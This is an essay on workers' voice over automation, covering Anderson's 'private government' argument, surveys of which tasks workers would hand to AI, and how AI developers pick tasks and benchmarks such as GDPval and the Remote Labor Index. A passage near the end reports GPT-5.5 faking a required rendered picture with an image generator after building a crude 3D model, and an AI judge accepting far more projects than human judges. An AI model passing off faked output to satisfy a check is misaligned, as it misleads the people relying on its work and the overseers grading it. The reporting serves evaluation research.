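In the lectures *When the Market Was “Left”* and *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes the typical employer as a kind of government, one that most Americans work under. In her description, it gives almost everyone a superior to obey and owns all the equipment. Its orders can change without notice, and its subjects can't remove the people in charge.

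Anderson holds that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. They lack what she calls republican freedom, which means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary, unaccountable will. They lack this freedom even under a kind boss, because he can still choose to treat them badly.

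Anderson accepts that firms need managers. No contract can list everything a worker may have to do, so someone has to be able to reassign tasks. From the Civil War to the First World War, some New England factories used independent contractors instead. The contractors hoarded information, delayed innovations and wore out the machines. She argues that such failures explain why firms have a hierarchy, but not why managers are unaccountable to the workers below them.

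She considers four ways to protect people from this power.

- They can leave, but many would only be swapping one private government for another. Some have also signed noncompete clauses, which bar them from working for a rival.
- Rules can limit managers' discretion, but managers need some of it to deal with the unexpected.
- Legal rights can forbid the worst abuses. But the same minimum has to suit every workplace, and enforcement is weakest for the least advantaged.
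- Voice can adapt rules to local conditions, and it makes managers answerable to the people they manage. Anderson thinks nothing else can replace it, though she does not defend one particular model.

Her critics think workers are protected enough by being able to leave. In Cetty's summary, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that firms offer freedom at work because it attracts staff more cheaply than higher wages do. Michael Munger adds that if workers valued having a say more than pay, some firms would already be offering it. Jacob Levy and Jessica Flanigan point out that people choose their employer but mostly don't choose their state.

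Cetty replies that these arguments largely assume full employment, which is rare. He also cites a survey of 11,505 people in which 18% were working under a noncompete clause, of whom more than 30% first heard of it after accepting the job. Anderson draws a comparison with the old marriage law under which a wife lost the right to own property or keep her wages. Women's consent to marry did not justify those terms, which were the only ones on offer.

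The critics are right that a job is easier to leave than a country, and Anderson grants this. This difference weakens her comparison, but the problem remains for people who have few other job offers.

Anderson's argument also gives workers a stronger claim to a say over some kinds of automation than others. A script that dictates every word of an interview extends a manager's control over the reporter, while software that transcribes the recording hardly does, unless the publisher uses it to decide whom to dismiss. Some philosophers who share her concern with arbitrary power would give workers only as much say as is needed to prevent abuse of that power, and could leave the choice of transcription software to the publisher.

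### Costs the firm does not count

Teleperformance, which runs call centres in Colombia, uses AI to analyse video and sound from its employees' homes. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the system sends managers screenshots when someone eats at the desk or looks at a phone. The company pays for the software, but its employees' loss of privacy at home costs it nothing unless they quit or demand more pay.

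Lost wages can work the same way. In the earlier example, reporters earn $30 an hour and could earn $24 elsewhere, and a machine does an hour's work for $27. The publisher saves $3 an hour by automating, and the reporter loses $6. If the reporters and the publisher negotiated, the reporters could offer to work for $26.50. The publisher would then save $3.50 an hour without automating, and the reporters would lose $3.50 instead of $6.

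A publisher could also make the threat with a machine that really costs $32. Reporters who can see the figures would know the publisher was bluffing, so even the right to information can be worth money. However, the example is only partly encouraging for advocates of voice, because the reporters keep their tasks but take a pay cut, and the work is no better than before.

### The case against

Owners carry the financial risk of a bad machine, so they have a strong reason to choose well. Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Rights and Production Functions*, analysed how a firm's output depends on who holds the right to make decisions. They were among the scholars who expected codetermined firms to struggle to compete with ordinary ones.

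*Why Has the Labor-Managed Firm Failed*, which draws on the experience of Yugoslavia, attributes the poor investment decisions of worker-run firms to their property rights. For example, a press that costs $100,000 and saves $20,000 a year for ten years is a good investment. But a worker who will retire in three years and has no share to sell would vote against it, because she would see only $60,000 of the savings.

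Advocates reply that workers carry risk too, since a reporter has one job while a shareholder can own parts of fifty companies. They also deny that ownership determines who may give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Christopher McMahon, who notes that lending friends your car does not give you authority over everything they do with it. The worker who won't pay for the press is a serious problem for firms that workers run, but a less serious one where workers share control with owners who can outvote them.

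**Incumbents may block gains to other people.** If a machine did the reporters' work for $10 an hour, automation would save $20 an hour and cost each reporter $6. Reporters with a veto could hold out for most of the $20, leaving little for readers. Professions already behave this way. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association has resisted letting other health workers do more of what doctors do. Unions have often excluded people by sex, race or migration status, as the London compositors did with women.

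Advocates can answer that owners don't represent readers or job seekers either, and that a hospital could give patients seats alongside staff. But each added group has its own interests to reconcile with the others'. Anderson herself concedes that negotiating among workers with different skills seems costly and that unions' monopoly power causes inefficiency.

Consulting workers is slow. If transcription software saves $74 on each of the 100 hours a reporter records in a year, it saves $7,400 a year, and six months of talks would cost the publisher $3,700 per reporter in lost savings. But elected representatives can decide faster than a meeting of everyone, and people who helped make a decision may resist it less, whereas Taylor's machinists held out against his orders for three years.

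**Firms that consult workers may lose business to firms that don't.** If one newspaper keeps people on fact checking and its rival doesn't, the rival can charge less. Anderson thinks American firms fight unions so hard because of this disadvantage, since bargaining in the US usually covers a single firm. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes industry-wide bargaining and industry standard boards. Rivals would then face the same rules, though websites based abroad would not.

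Critics sometimes add that competition forces codetermined firms to act like all the others. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that worker voice ruins firms, because workers' representatives who can't change anything can't do much damage.

### Who speaks for people outside the room

Even a vote for every employee would leave out many of the people a decision affects. Freelancers who sell articles to a newspaper lose work if software writes the articles, but they have no seat on its works council. Some of Anderson's readers see gig work as an escape from bosses. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, asks whether gig work calls for new concepts to understand the firm. Cetty answers that gig work is too small to free many people from bosses, since online platforms provided income to only about 1% of the American workforce in 2016.

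Future workers have no one to vote on their behalf. Reporters, for example, could agree to let software take over all the work beginners do in return for a guarantee of their own jobs. Everyone who made the agreement would gain at the expense of students who had not yet applied for reporting jobs.

Workers abroad can be left out of decisions even in firms committed to workplace democracy. Mondragon, a group of Basque cooperatives with over 70,000 workers, has drawn criticism for not always applying its principles in the subsidiaries it bought.

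Unions fill some of these gaps, but they are themselves divided. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that unions welcome construction work on data centres but fear that AI will replace other jobs. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes members pushing back against leaders who embrace AI.

Advocates can reasonably say that including some of the affected people is better than including none, though this isn't always true, because those included may use their vote to shift costs onto the rest. Laws can protect those left out from the worst of this, so ordinary politics is still needed even when workers have a say.

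### Disputes that evidence could settle

No study can show whether people are owed a say that makes everyone slightly poorer. But several of the claims above are factual.

Among 28,007 European employees, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found a stronger link between exposure to AI and its use where people could influence decisions about their work. This is evidence against the idea that consultation slows adoption. But firms that consult may also be better run in other ways, and workers who welcome a tool might still vote against one that would replace them.

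*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) cites a 16% rise in "productivity surplus" at manufacturing workplaces that gave workers a voice, which is evidence against the claim that voice wastes time. But good managers may be more willing to listen, which could explain the rise. The paper also sets out a randomized study of about 2,000 consultants, which compares surveys run by people, conversations with an AI, and no organised channel. That design can separate the effect of listening from the quality of the firm, but it tests only being heard, not sharing power in the decision.

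Munger's claim that workers prefer pay to a vote can also be tested. Anderson cites a survey in which 85% of American workers wanted management and workers to run firms jointly. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, so offering people a vote in exchange for, say, 2% of their pay would be a more convincing test.

### Reaching the laboratory

Reporters who object to fact-checking software can take their objections to their publisher, which employs them, needs their cooperation and may have a contract with their union. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), unions bargaining with employers have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement.

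Reporters don't work for the laboratory that trained the model, so they can't strike against it or elect anyone to its board. The laboratory may have chosen its training tasks long before their publisher saw a demonstration. Reporters can persuade one newspaper to reject a product, but that doesn't get anyone to build a better one. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asks in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for worker input during research and development as well as in deployment and bargaining.

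Such input could take several forms.

- A laboratory could ask nurses, drawn by lot, to choose the tasks in a nursing benchmark and decide what counts as a good answer. They could also name tasks they want to keep.
- Workers could bargain over whether recordings of their work become training data, and at what price. Acemoglu and colleagues want laws that give people more ownership of their expertise.
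- Governments could attach conditions to public money. The United States spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and it could require grant holders to design tools with the people who will use them.
- An industry board could publish a list of tools that both employers and workers want, so that start-ups would know there was a market.

All of these are weaker than a works council's veto. A laboratory can ignore its panel of nurses, and it has more reason to do so if a rival has no panel. Only bargaining over data gives workers something to withhold, and only if the laboratory can't get similar data elsewhere.

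Laboratories also train models for general abilities. A model that gets better at weighing evidence will get better at checking facts, even if a panel of reporters excluded fact-checking from the benchmark. Workers can therefore expect more influence over the products that companies build on a model than over what the model can do.

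## Which tasks workers want to hand over and which to keep

Few workers have a say in what gets automated, but researchers have begun to ask them which tasks they would hand over and which they would keep. Their answers matter to the dispute between defenders of market prices and advocates of meaningful work. If workers want to give up the tasks that machines can most easily take over, the two camps will agree about most cases.

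### The WORKBank survey

Shao and colleagues collected such answers between January and May 2025 in a database called WORKBank. They took tasks from O*NET that people do on a computer at least once a month. They recruited workers through LinkedIn, the freelance marketplace Upwork and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents, they had answers from 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

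Each person rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation. They first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. Before rating each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job. The researchers then told them to suppose an AI system could do the task completely, and asked "how much do you want it to do it for you?" The options ran from 1 (not at all) through 3 (moderately) to 5 (entirely).

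Shao and colleagues count an average answer above 3 as a positive attitude to automation, and 46.1% of the tasks met that threshold. Strong averages in either direction were rare, with 7.1% of tasks at 4 or more and 6.2% at 2 or less.

An average can hide disagreement, though. If the six reporters from the section on meaningful work who dread fact checking answer 5 and the four who enjoy it answer 1, the average is 3.4. Fact checking then counts as a task reporters want automated, although four of them want no automation at all. The averages are also unstable, because WORKBank has at most about eight ratings per task. One person answering 5 instead of 1 moves an average of eight ratings by half a point.

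Among people who answered 3 or higher, 69% said automation would free their time for high-value work. Some 47% said the task was repetitive, the same share said automation would improve quality, and about a quarter found the task stressful. People who gave the most common reason are partly predicting what their employers will do. For example, a reporter who gives up transcribing to do more interviews is trusting the publisher not to cut staff instead.

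People wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed and of tasks where they feared losing their job, but both links were weak. In the interviews, 28% expressed worry or dislike when they described how they might use AI. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. Workers in arts, design and media stood out, with only 17% of their tasks averaging above 3. One wanted help with the tedious parts of the workflow but asked for "No content creation".

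### What workers want and what AI can do

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners how well current systems could do each task. Combining the two ratings gives four zones.

| | AI can do the task | AI cannot do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | Automation "Green Light" | R&D Opportunity |
| **Workers do not** | Automation "Red Light" | Low Priority |

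The tasks spread across all four zones. The rank correlation between what workers wanted and what experts thought possible was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Experts therefore rated AI as only slightly more capable of the tasks workers wanted to hand over than of the ones they wanted to keep. This counts against the hope that the cheapest order in which to automate tasks will also be the one workers like. The evidence is only indirect, because a firm's costs also depend on wages and on the time people spend checking the AI's work.

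Tasks can also change zones, because better AI moves them from the right-hand column to the left. A task that workers want to keep can start as a low priority and become a red light even if no developer set out to automate it. The experts rated the tasks in early 2025, so the left-hand column must have grown a good deal since.

WORKBank also uses the five-level scale of human involvement, from H1 (the AI works alone) to H5 (the AI can't work without continuous human involvement). In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and less on the rest. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5. The experts rated 16 occupations mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

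Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but they describe the answers as the levels workers desire. An editor who answers H5 may love editing or may think that AI edits badly. Since distrust of AI was the most common worry in the interviews, part of the gap between workers and experts is probably a disagreement about how good AI is. Experience with AI could close that part of the gap, but it would not change the mind of an editor who loves editing.

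### Pointless tasks and pleasant ones

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, tested Graeber's idea of worthless work on individual tasks, using ratings of 171 tasks that Ranjit and colleagues had collected from American workers. Five statements measured how worthless a task felt, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task scored one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to hand it to AI was 0.39 points higher on the same five-point question that WORKBank used.

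The ratings differed within jobs as well as between them. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less so.

Workers will gladly give up tasks that feel pointless to them, but this doesn't show that the tasks are pointless. Processing loan applications scored high on worthlessness, yet applicants need it done to get their loans. Ghia and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that automation could preserve the function of such tasks while sparing people the work.

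A result from Ranjit and colleagues suggests that AI does not reach these tasks first. They reported that AI is more likely to affect tasks people enjoy, but their evidence is weaker than that claim implies. They measured exposure with an index that links AI patents to O*NET tasks, and counted the top quarter as likely to be exposed. Because 171 tasks were too few to cover the economy, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, fill in the survey as if it were a worker in each occupation. The main comparison uses the model's ratings, which cover 10,131 tasks.

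| What the task involves | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed ones (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| New ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Feeling happy and positive | +0.13 |
| Freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Feeling socially supported | −0.11 |
| Building relationships | −0.15 |
| Emotional awareness | −0.21 |
| In-person interaction | −0.23 |

These gaps are small. On any one task, the model's rating differed from a worker's by about 1.1 points on average, slightly more than two workers' ratings differed from each other. Averaging over thousands of tasks removes random errors but not a consistent bias, such as a tendency GPT-4o might have to treat design work as creative.

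Ranjit and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with the human ratings alone, and found the same pattern on all seven qualities except creativity, which had the largest gap. They suggest that people underestimated how novel their tasks were and that the model drew finer distinctions. That is hard to accept for a survey about how work feels, because workers know better than a model whether they find a task creative. The results for happiness and freedom are more believable, but those gaps are only about a tenth of a point. They cast doubt on the promise that AI will take the drudgery first, but don't show that it will mostly take the enjoyable work.

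### Straightforward or polite

A worker may be happy to use AI for a task but dislike the system someone builds for it. Ranjit and colleagues therefore asked workers which traits an AI system for their tasks should have, and asked 197 developers how they would design one.

Workers and developers disagreed most about whether AI should be straightforward, as workers wanted, or polite, as developers did. In the model-generated ratings, this gap averaged 1.6 points across the 16 sectors where it was statistically clear, and it reached 2.8 points in factory production. The human ratings showed the same pattern. Workers also preferred tolerant, practical and flexible systems, while developers leaned towards strict, imaginative and determined ones. Both groups wanted AI that adapts to the person it is helping and shows deep understanding.

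Ranjit and colleagues give the example of a production engineer who asks about a fault and gets long, polite paragraphs instead of a short checklist. But their question about politeness was odd, because the polite option was "Be polite even if that means not being fully honest". It seems unlikely that many developers want a power station's monitoring system to give dishonest answers, so some may have answered as if the question were only about good manners.

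The developers were also Prolific members who worked in coding, technical writing or systems administration and used AI every week. Few of them are likely to decide how a leading laboratory trains its models, but their answers show how ordinary software staff imagine an assistant for other people's jobs. This matters because such staff build many of the tools that firms use.

### What software developers keep for themselves

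Software developers have used generative AI at work for longer than most people, so their preferences draw on more experience. For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025 and got 860 usable responses. The developers rated tasks in their own areas of work, from a list of 20, on how valuable and demanding each was, whether they were accountable for the result, and how well it fitted their interests and identity. They then reported how open they were to AI support and how often they used it.

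Developers were more open to AI on tasks that were valuable or demanding, and on tasks they were accountable for. They were less open to it on tasks they identified with, yet they used it more on those tasks. For example, 97% of developers identified with coding, but they also used AI heavily for it and wanted better support. Choudhuri and colleagues class the effects of identity on openness and on use as medium-sized.

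Their comments suggest an explanation. One developer wrote, "I do not want AI to handle writing code for me", because coding was the enjoyable core of the job. Another wanted AI to generate routine code and test cases, "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Many seem to hand over the tedious steps within coding while keeping the decisions. WORKBank can't show this because it scores each task as a whole.

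Developers wanted AI to take on more documentation work, which only 31% of them identified with. They also wanted help setting up and monitoring systems, as long as a person approved any change to a live product. They wanted almost no AI involvement in mentoring, which they said depends on relationships, and one pointed out that the mentor learns from it too. Someone who values mentoring only for what it does for the beginner could easily miss that benefit.

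Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its staff may use them partly because their employer expects it. About 15% of the people emailed replied, and Choudhuri and colleagues excluded the few who had never used AI tools. The survey therefore leaves out some of the people most opposed to AI. It also predates agents that can do a day's programming on their own, and a developer who was glad to hand over routine code in 2025 may feel differently about handing over the whole program.

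### Delegating at work and at home

People don't risk their wages by delegating tasks outside paid work, so comparing those tasks with paid ones helps to show what holds people back. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey had five scenarios for each of nine areas of life. Each person saw one scenario per area, chosen at random, and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

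| Area | Average amount to delegate (0–4) | Median one-time payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

People wanted to delegate less of their work than of their travel planning, yet they offered to pay three times as much for help with work. A company would automate travel planning first if it went by how much people wanted to delegate, but work first if it went by how much they offered to pay. People may pay more for help at work because it could earn them something. The payments were hypothetical, however, and almost 30% of the offers were zero.

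Trust mattered most to how much people would delegate. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more delegation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with only 0.08 points less. These results don't show that most reluctance will fade as AI becomes more reliable, because people may be slower to trust a machine with the things they care about. Some of their attachment to the activity would then show up as distrust.

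Many people also wanted to split the task with the AI. Two thirds of the written answers about how the AI should work included a request for help or collaboration, almost half included a request for the AI to act by itself, and a quarter included both. One person wanted an AI to adjust the management of a health condition "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". A survey that asks only how much to automate would put this person near the top of the scale without recording that they want to approve major changes.

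### Jobs the public would keep for people

In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked the public, not just workers, about AI in whole occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 American adults rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was then and next imagining AI that did the job better than people and at a lower cost.

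The public supported automating 30% of occupations under the first condition and 58% under the second. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about AI's performance and will weaken as AI improves. They also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Some jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits even when AI was better and cheaper. They say these jobs involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership.

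People mostly object to AI replacing workers. In *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94–96% of respondents accepted AI as a tool that supports human workers. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted to delegate least in mental health, but about two thirds of the answers still gave AI some part in it. A therapist could therefore hand over the paperwork without offending many people, which a rating of the whole occupation doesn't show.

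The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Almost all of them must come from people who have never done the job they rated. The public was ready for cashiers' work to be automated before the technology was ready, but that doesn't show what cashiers want. Public opinion protects work that people value receiving, such as care, but not jobs that matter mainly to the people who hold them.

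### Saying and doing

Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so it would help to compare what they say with what they do. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation in WORKBank accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use in winter 2024–25. Shao and colleagues read this as a sign of unmet need, since early users of chatbots came mostly from other jobs. The low share could also mean that those occupations employ few people, or that wanting a task gone is not enough to make someone learn a new tool.

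*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative American survey to measure who uses generative AI for which tasks. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it. Exposure scores explain only some of the differences in use between tasks. Access and training may explain part of the variation among colleagues, but it could also reflect disagreement about which tasks to hand over, like that of the ten reporters about fact checking.

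Workers' behaviour is also an imperfect measure of what they want. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a longer contract, which depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often, and their work got worse. A firm that inferred preferences from this behaviour would have concluded that the workers disliked a tool that was helping them.

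Fear of losing a job distorts stated wishes in a similar way. A reporter who dreads fact checking might rate her wish to hand it over at 5 if her job were safe, but at 2 if she expected the publisher to cut her hours. The 2 looks like attachment to the task, but she would rather have her hours guaranteed than keep the fact checking. WORKBank asks workers to think about job security before they answer, which makes this fear more likely to affect the rating without separating out its effect. Asking twice, as Friis and Riley do, would separate it if the second question told workers to assume their pay and hours were secure.

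The samples lean towards people comfortable with AI. Among Wheeler and colleagues' respondents, 62% viewed it positively, and Ranjit and colleagues warn that Prolific underrepresents people in low-paid and less digital jobs. The surveys of workers' own tasks also leave out most physical work, so they don't show whether, for example, a carer would welcome a hoist.

These weaknesses matter more once others build on the ratings. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) proposes a way to weight the items in AI benchmarks and uses WORKBank's ratings as a proxy for workers' welfare. A type of work scores higher if many of its tasks average at least 3.5 on the desire question. Using the ratings may be better than ignoring workers, but they record what people expected to like in early 2025, which can differ from what makes them better off.

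### How work feels once people use AI

Preferences may also change with use. People in Wheeler and colleagues' survey who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, and the Microsoft developers with more AI experience were more open to AI support. Either using AI made people more favorable to it or those who already favored it tried it first, and surveys taken at one moment can't show which.

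*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup survey report, finds that frequent AI users report spending less time searching for information and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate or in their mental effort. These reports fit poorly with both the hope that AI will make work lighter and the fear that it will take the meaning out of work, which *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found among American adults.

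However, people may enjoy their work more while finding it less meaningful. Choudhuri and colleagues cite industry research in which developers who used AI were more satisfied and more often absorbed in their work, but spent less time on work they considered valuable. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study of young professionals who felt less accomplished when ChatGPT took away the challenge and the authorship. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research in which people felt less ownership of text they published when AI had written it for them.

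So a reporter could find her week more pleasant and be less proud of it. Most of the surveys ask how much of a task people would give up, and her answer would depend on whether she was thinking of enjoyment or pride. A newsroom could learn more by giving the software to a random half of its reporters and asking all of them about both enjoyment and pride before the trial starts and again six months later.

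## What AI developers actually aim at

AI companies can set their targets without reading the surveys that show which tasks workers would hand over. Some companies say what work they consider valuable, while others show it through the tasks they use to train and test their models.

### The wage bill as a market

OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence leaves open whether "most economically valuable work" means most tasks, most hours or most wages.

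Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, explicitly aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces and tests in which AI agents can practise. At its launch, it measured its potential market by what workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

No company could earn that much from automation, because competition among sellers of similar software would pass most of the savings on to customers.

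Measuring a market in wages also affects which products look worth building. By this measure, software that replaces reporters has a market as large as their combined pay, while software that helps them do something no newspaper does yet, such as phoning every school district in the state, has no market because it replaces nobody's wages. Economists who want to steer technology think such new tasks help workers most.

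### How OpenAI chose "economically valuable" tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain in *GDPval* how OpenAI turned the idea of economic value into a list of tasks. They chose occupations in four steps.

1. They took every sector that produced more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024, which gave them nine.
2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it.
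3. They kept occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. GPT-4o judged whether each O*NET task was digital, and a task counted for more if O*NET rated it as more relevant, important or frequent.
4. Within each sector, they ranked the remaining occupations by total wages and took the top five.

Patwardhan and colleagues ended up with 44 occupations because retail supplied only four. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. The researchers valued each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The average value was $391.

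The rule ranks work by market price, but the sector quotas change the result considerably. Reporters make the list with total wages of $4.4 billion because the information sector has few occupations, and concierges qualify through real estate with $1.8 billion. In professional services, the fifth occupation listed has total wages of $108.8 billion. No schoolteachers appear, either because education falls below the 5% line or because too little of their work is digital.

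Registered nurses have the second-largest wage bill on the list, at $323 billion. That figure, which helped put nursing on the list, includes pay for everything nurses do at the bedside, but GDPval leaves out physical tasks, communication between people and anything that requires personal information.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the cost of doing the tasks with AI. In their estimate, an expert reviews the AI's result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't better than an expert's own work. Computing costs less than $1 a task.

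| | Expert alone | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI results better than the expert's | | 12.5% | 39% |
| Reviewing the AI's result | | $86 | $86 |
| Expert's own work | $361 | $316 | $220 |
| **Total per task** | **$361** | **$402** | **$306** |

This estimate applies the cost rule with the cost of checking included. An AI has to beat the expert about 24% of the time to save money, and using GPT-4o loses money. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the expert 60% of the time, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which would bring the cost down to about $230. Even with a perfect model, review would cost $86 unless experts stopped checking. The estimate leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, and experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic.

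GDPval also makes the work simpler than it is in an office. Each task comes with all the information needed, and the AI can't ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 had to work out more of the context itself and did worse.

### Paying the freelancer's price

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used actual project prices instead of estimates in *Remote Labor Index*. They work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. They collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements and a 3D model of a ring. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. One score is the amount the AI would have earned,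 out of a possible $143,991.

The freelancers received an average of $41 for each old project they handed over. Clients had paid $633 for each project, which took 29 hours, on average. That is about $22 an hour, compared with about $45 for GDPval's tasks. Both tests value work by its market price, which depends on the market the work comes from.

Mazeika and colleagues didn't rank kinds of work by value. They started from Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that were hard to test.

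- They excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service.
- They excluded work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results.
- They excluded work that judges can't view in a web browser, such as desktop software.
- They left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects.

The final set covers 23 categories. Brand and Burnham point out that it leans towards multimedia because judges must be able to assess the output by eye or ear. A judge spends at most about 20 minutes on each project.

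At the launch in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the figure as 16.1% and dates it to July 2026.

People can test whether AI can do some kind of work without wanting to automate it. Mazeika and colleagues want policymakers to see automation coming, and they keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that nobody can train on them. The tests that developers use to guide their work are better evidence of developers' aims.

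### What developers test most

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O*NET's groups of occupations, and two people who checked 90 of the matches mostly agreed with them. They compared the number of benchmark tasks in each group with how many people work in it and what they earn.

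The tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, and most involve programming. Other office work gets very little attention, even though people do most of it on computers.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

If AI developers chose which work to automate first by total wages, they would start with managers. In OpenAI's figures, general and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year, twice as much as software developers.

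Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the skills the tests require. Two activities, getting information and working with computers, dominate the tests, though they account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment by the researchers' measure. The tests hardly cover interacting with other people, which is part of almost every job.

Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders follow "methodological convenience" more than economic value. Programming is convenient because builders can state the task clearly in words and check the result easily. The inference is reasonable given the pattern, but they didn't measure how easy each kind of work is to check.

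Their count is also an imperfect measure of what laboratories want. It covers only published benchmarks, while laboratories train on private material as well. It gives a benchmark with 300 sampled tasks more weight than one with 50, even if developers care more about the smaller one. The count shows where public testing happens, but finding out how closely private work follows it would require the laboratories' own lists of training tasks.

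### Why programming came first

Ease of checking matters because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer rewards the attempts that pass a check. A million checks would cost $10,000 if each meant running a program's tests for one cent, but $86 million if each required an expert review at GDPval's price of $86.

Using another AI to check a model's work goes badly for laboratories where judging the work takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier models, but it then accepted far too many projects from newer models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

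In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the model. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. If a laboratory trained an AI with a judge that never opened the file, it would reward the AI for faking the picture.

Defenders of market prices can reply that buyers also have to check the work. A task that is expensive for a laboratory to grade is often expensive for a firm to review, so by the cost rule both are right to automate it later. Much of management is like this, because nobody may know for a year whether a decision was good.

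Work that customers can easily judge may still be hard to benchmark. Someone who phones customer service knows within minutes whether the call solved her problem, but a benchmark builder would need a person to play the customer in every test. Mazeika and colleagues excluded customer service for that kind of reason, unrelated to its value to callers or its cost to firms.

Laboratories have their own reason to start with programming, since automating it speeds up AI research. Their engineers write code, so a model that codes well helps them build the next one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On this view, a task is valuable if automating it makes other tasks easier to automate. This measure differs from price, usefulness, workers' enjoyment or skill, though someone who expects AI to do most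 work eventually could see it as a way to satisfy all the others sooner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this argument, that software can help with work in many fields.

Another likely reason is that people who build AI systems know what good code looks like and can try a coding tool on their own work right away. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, released a preview of its AI coding assistant in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

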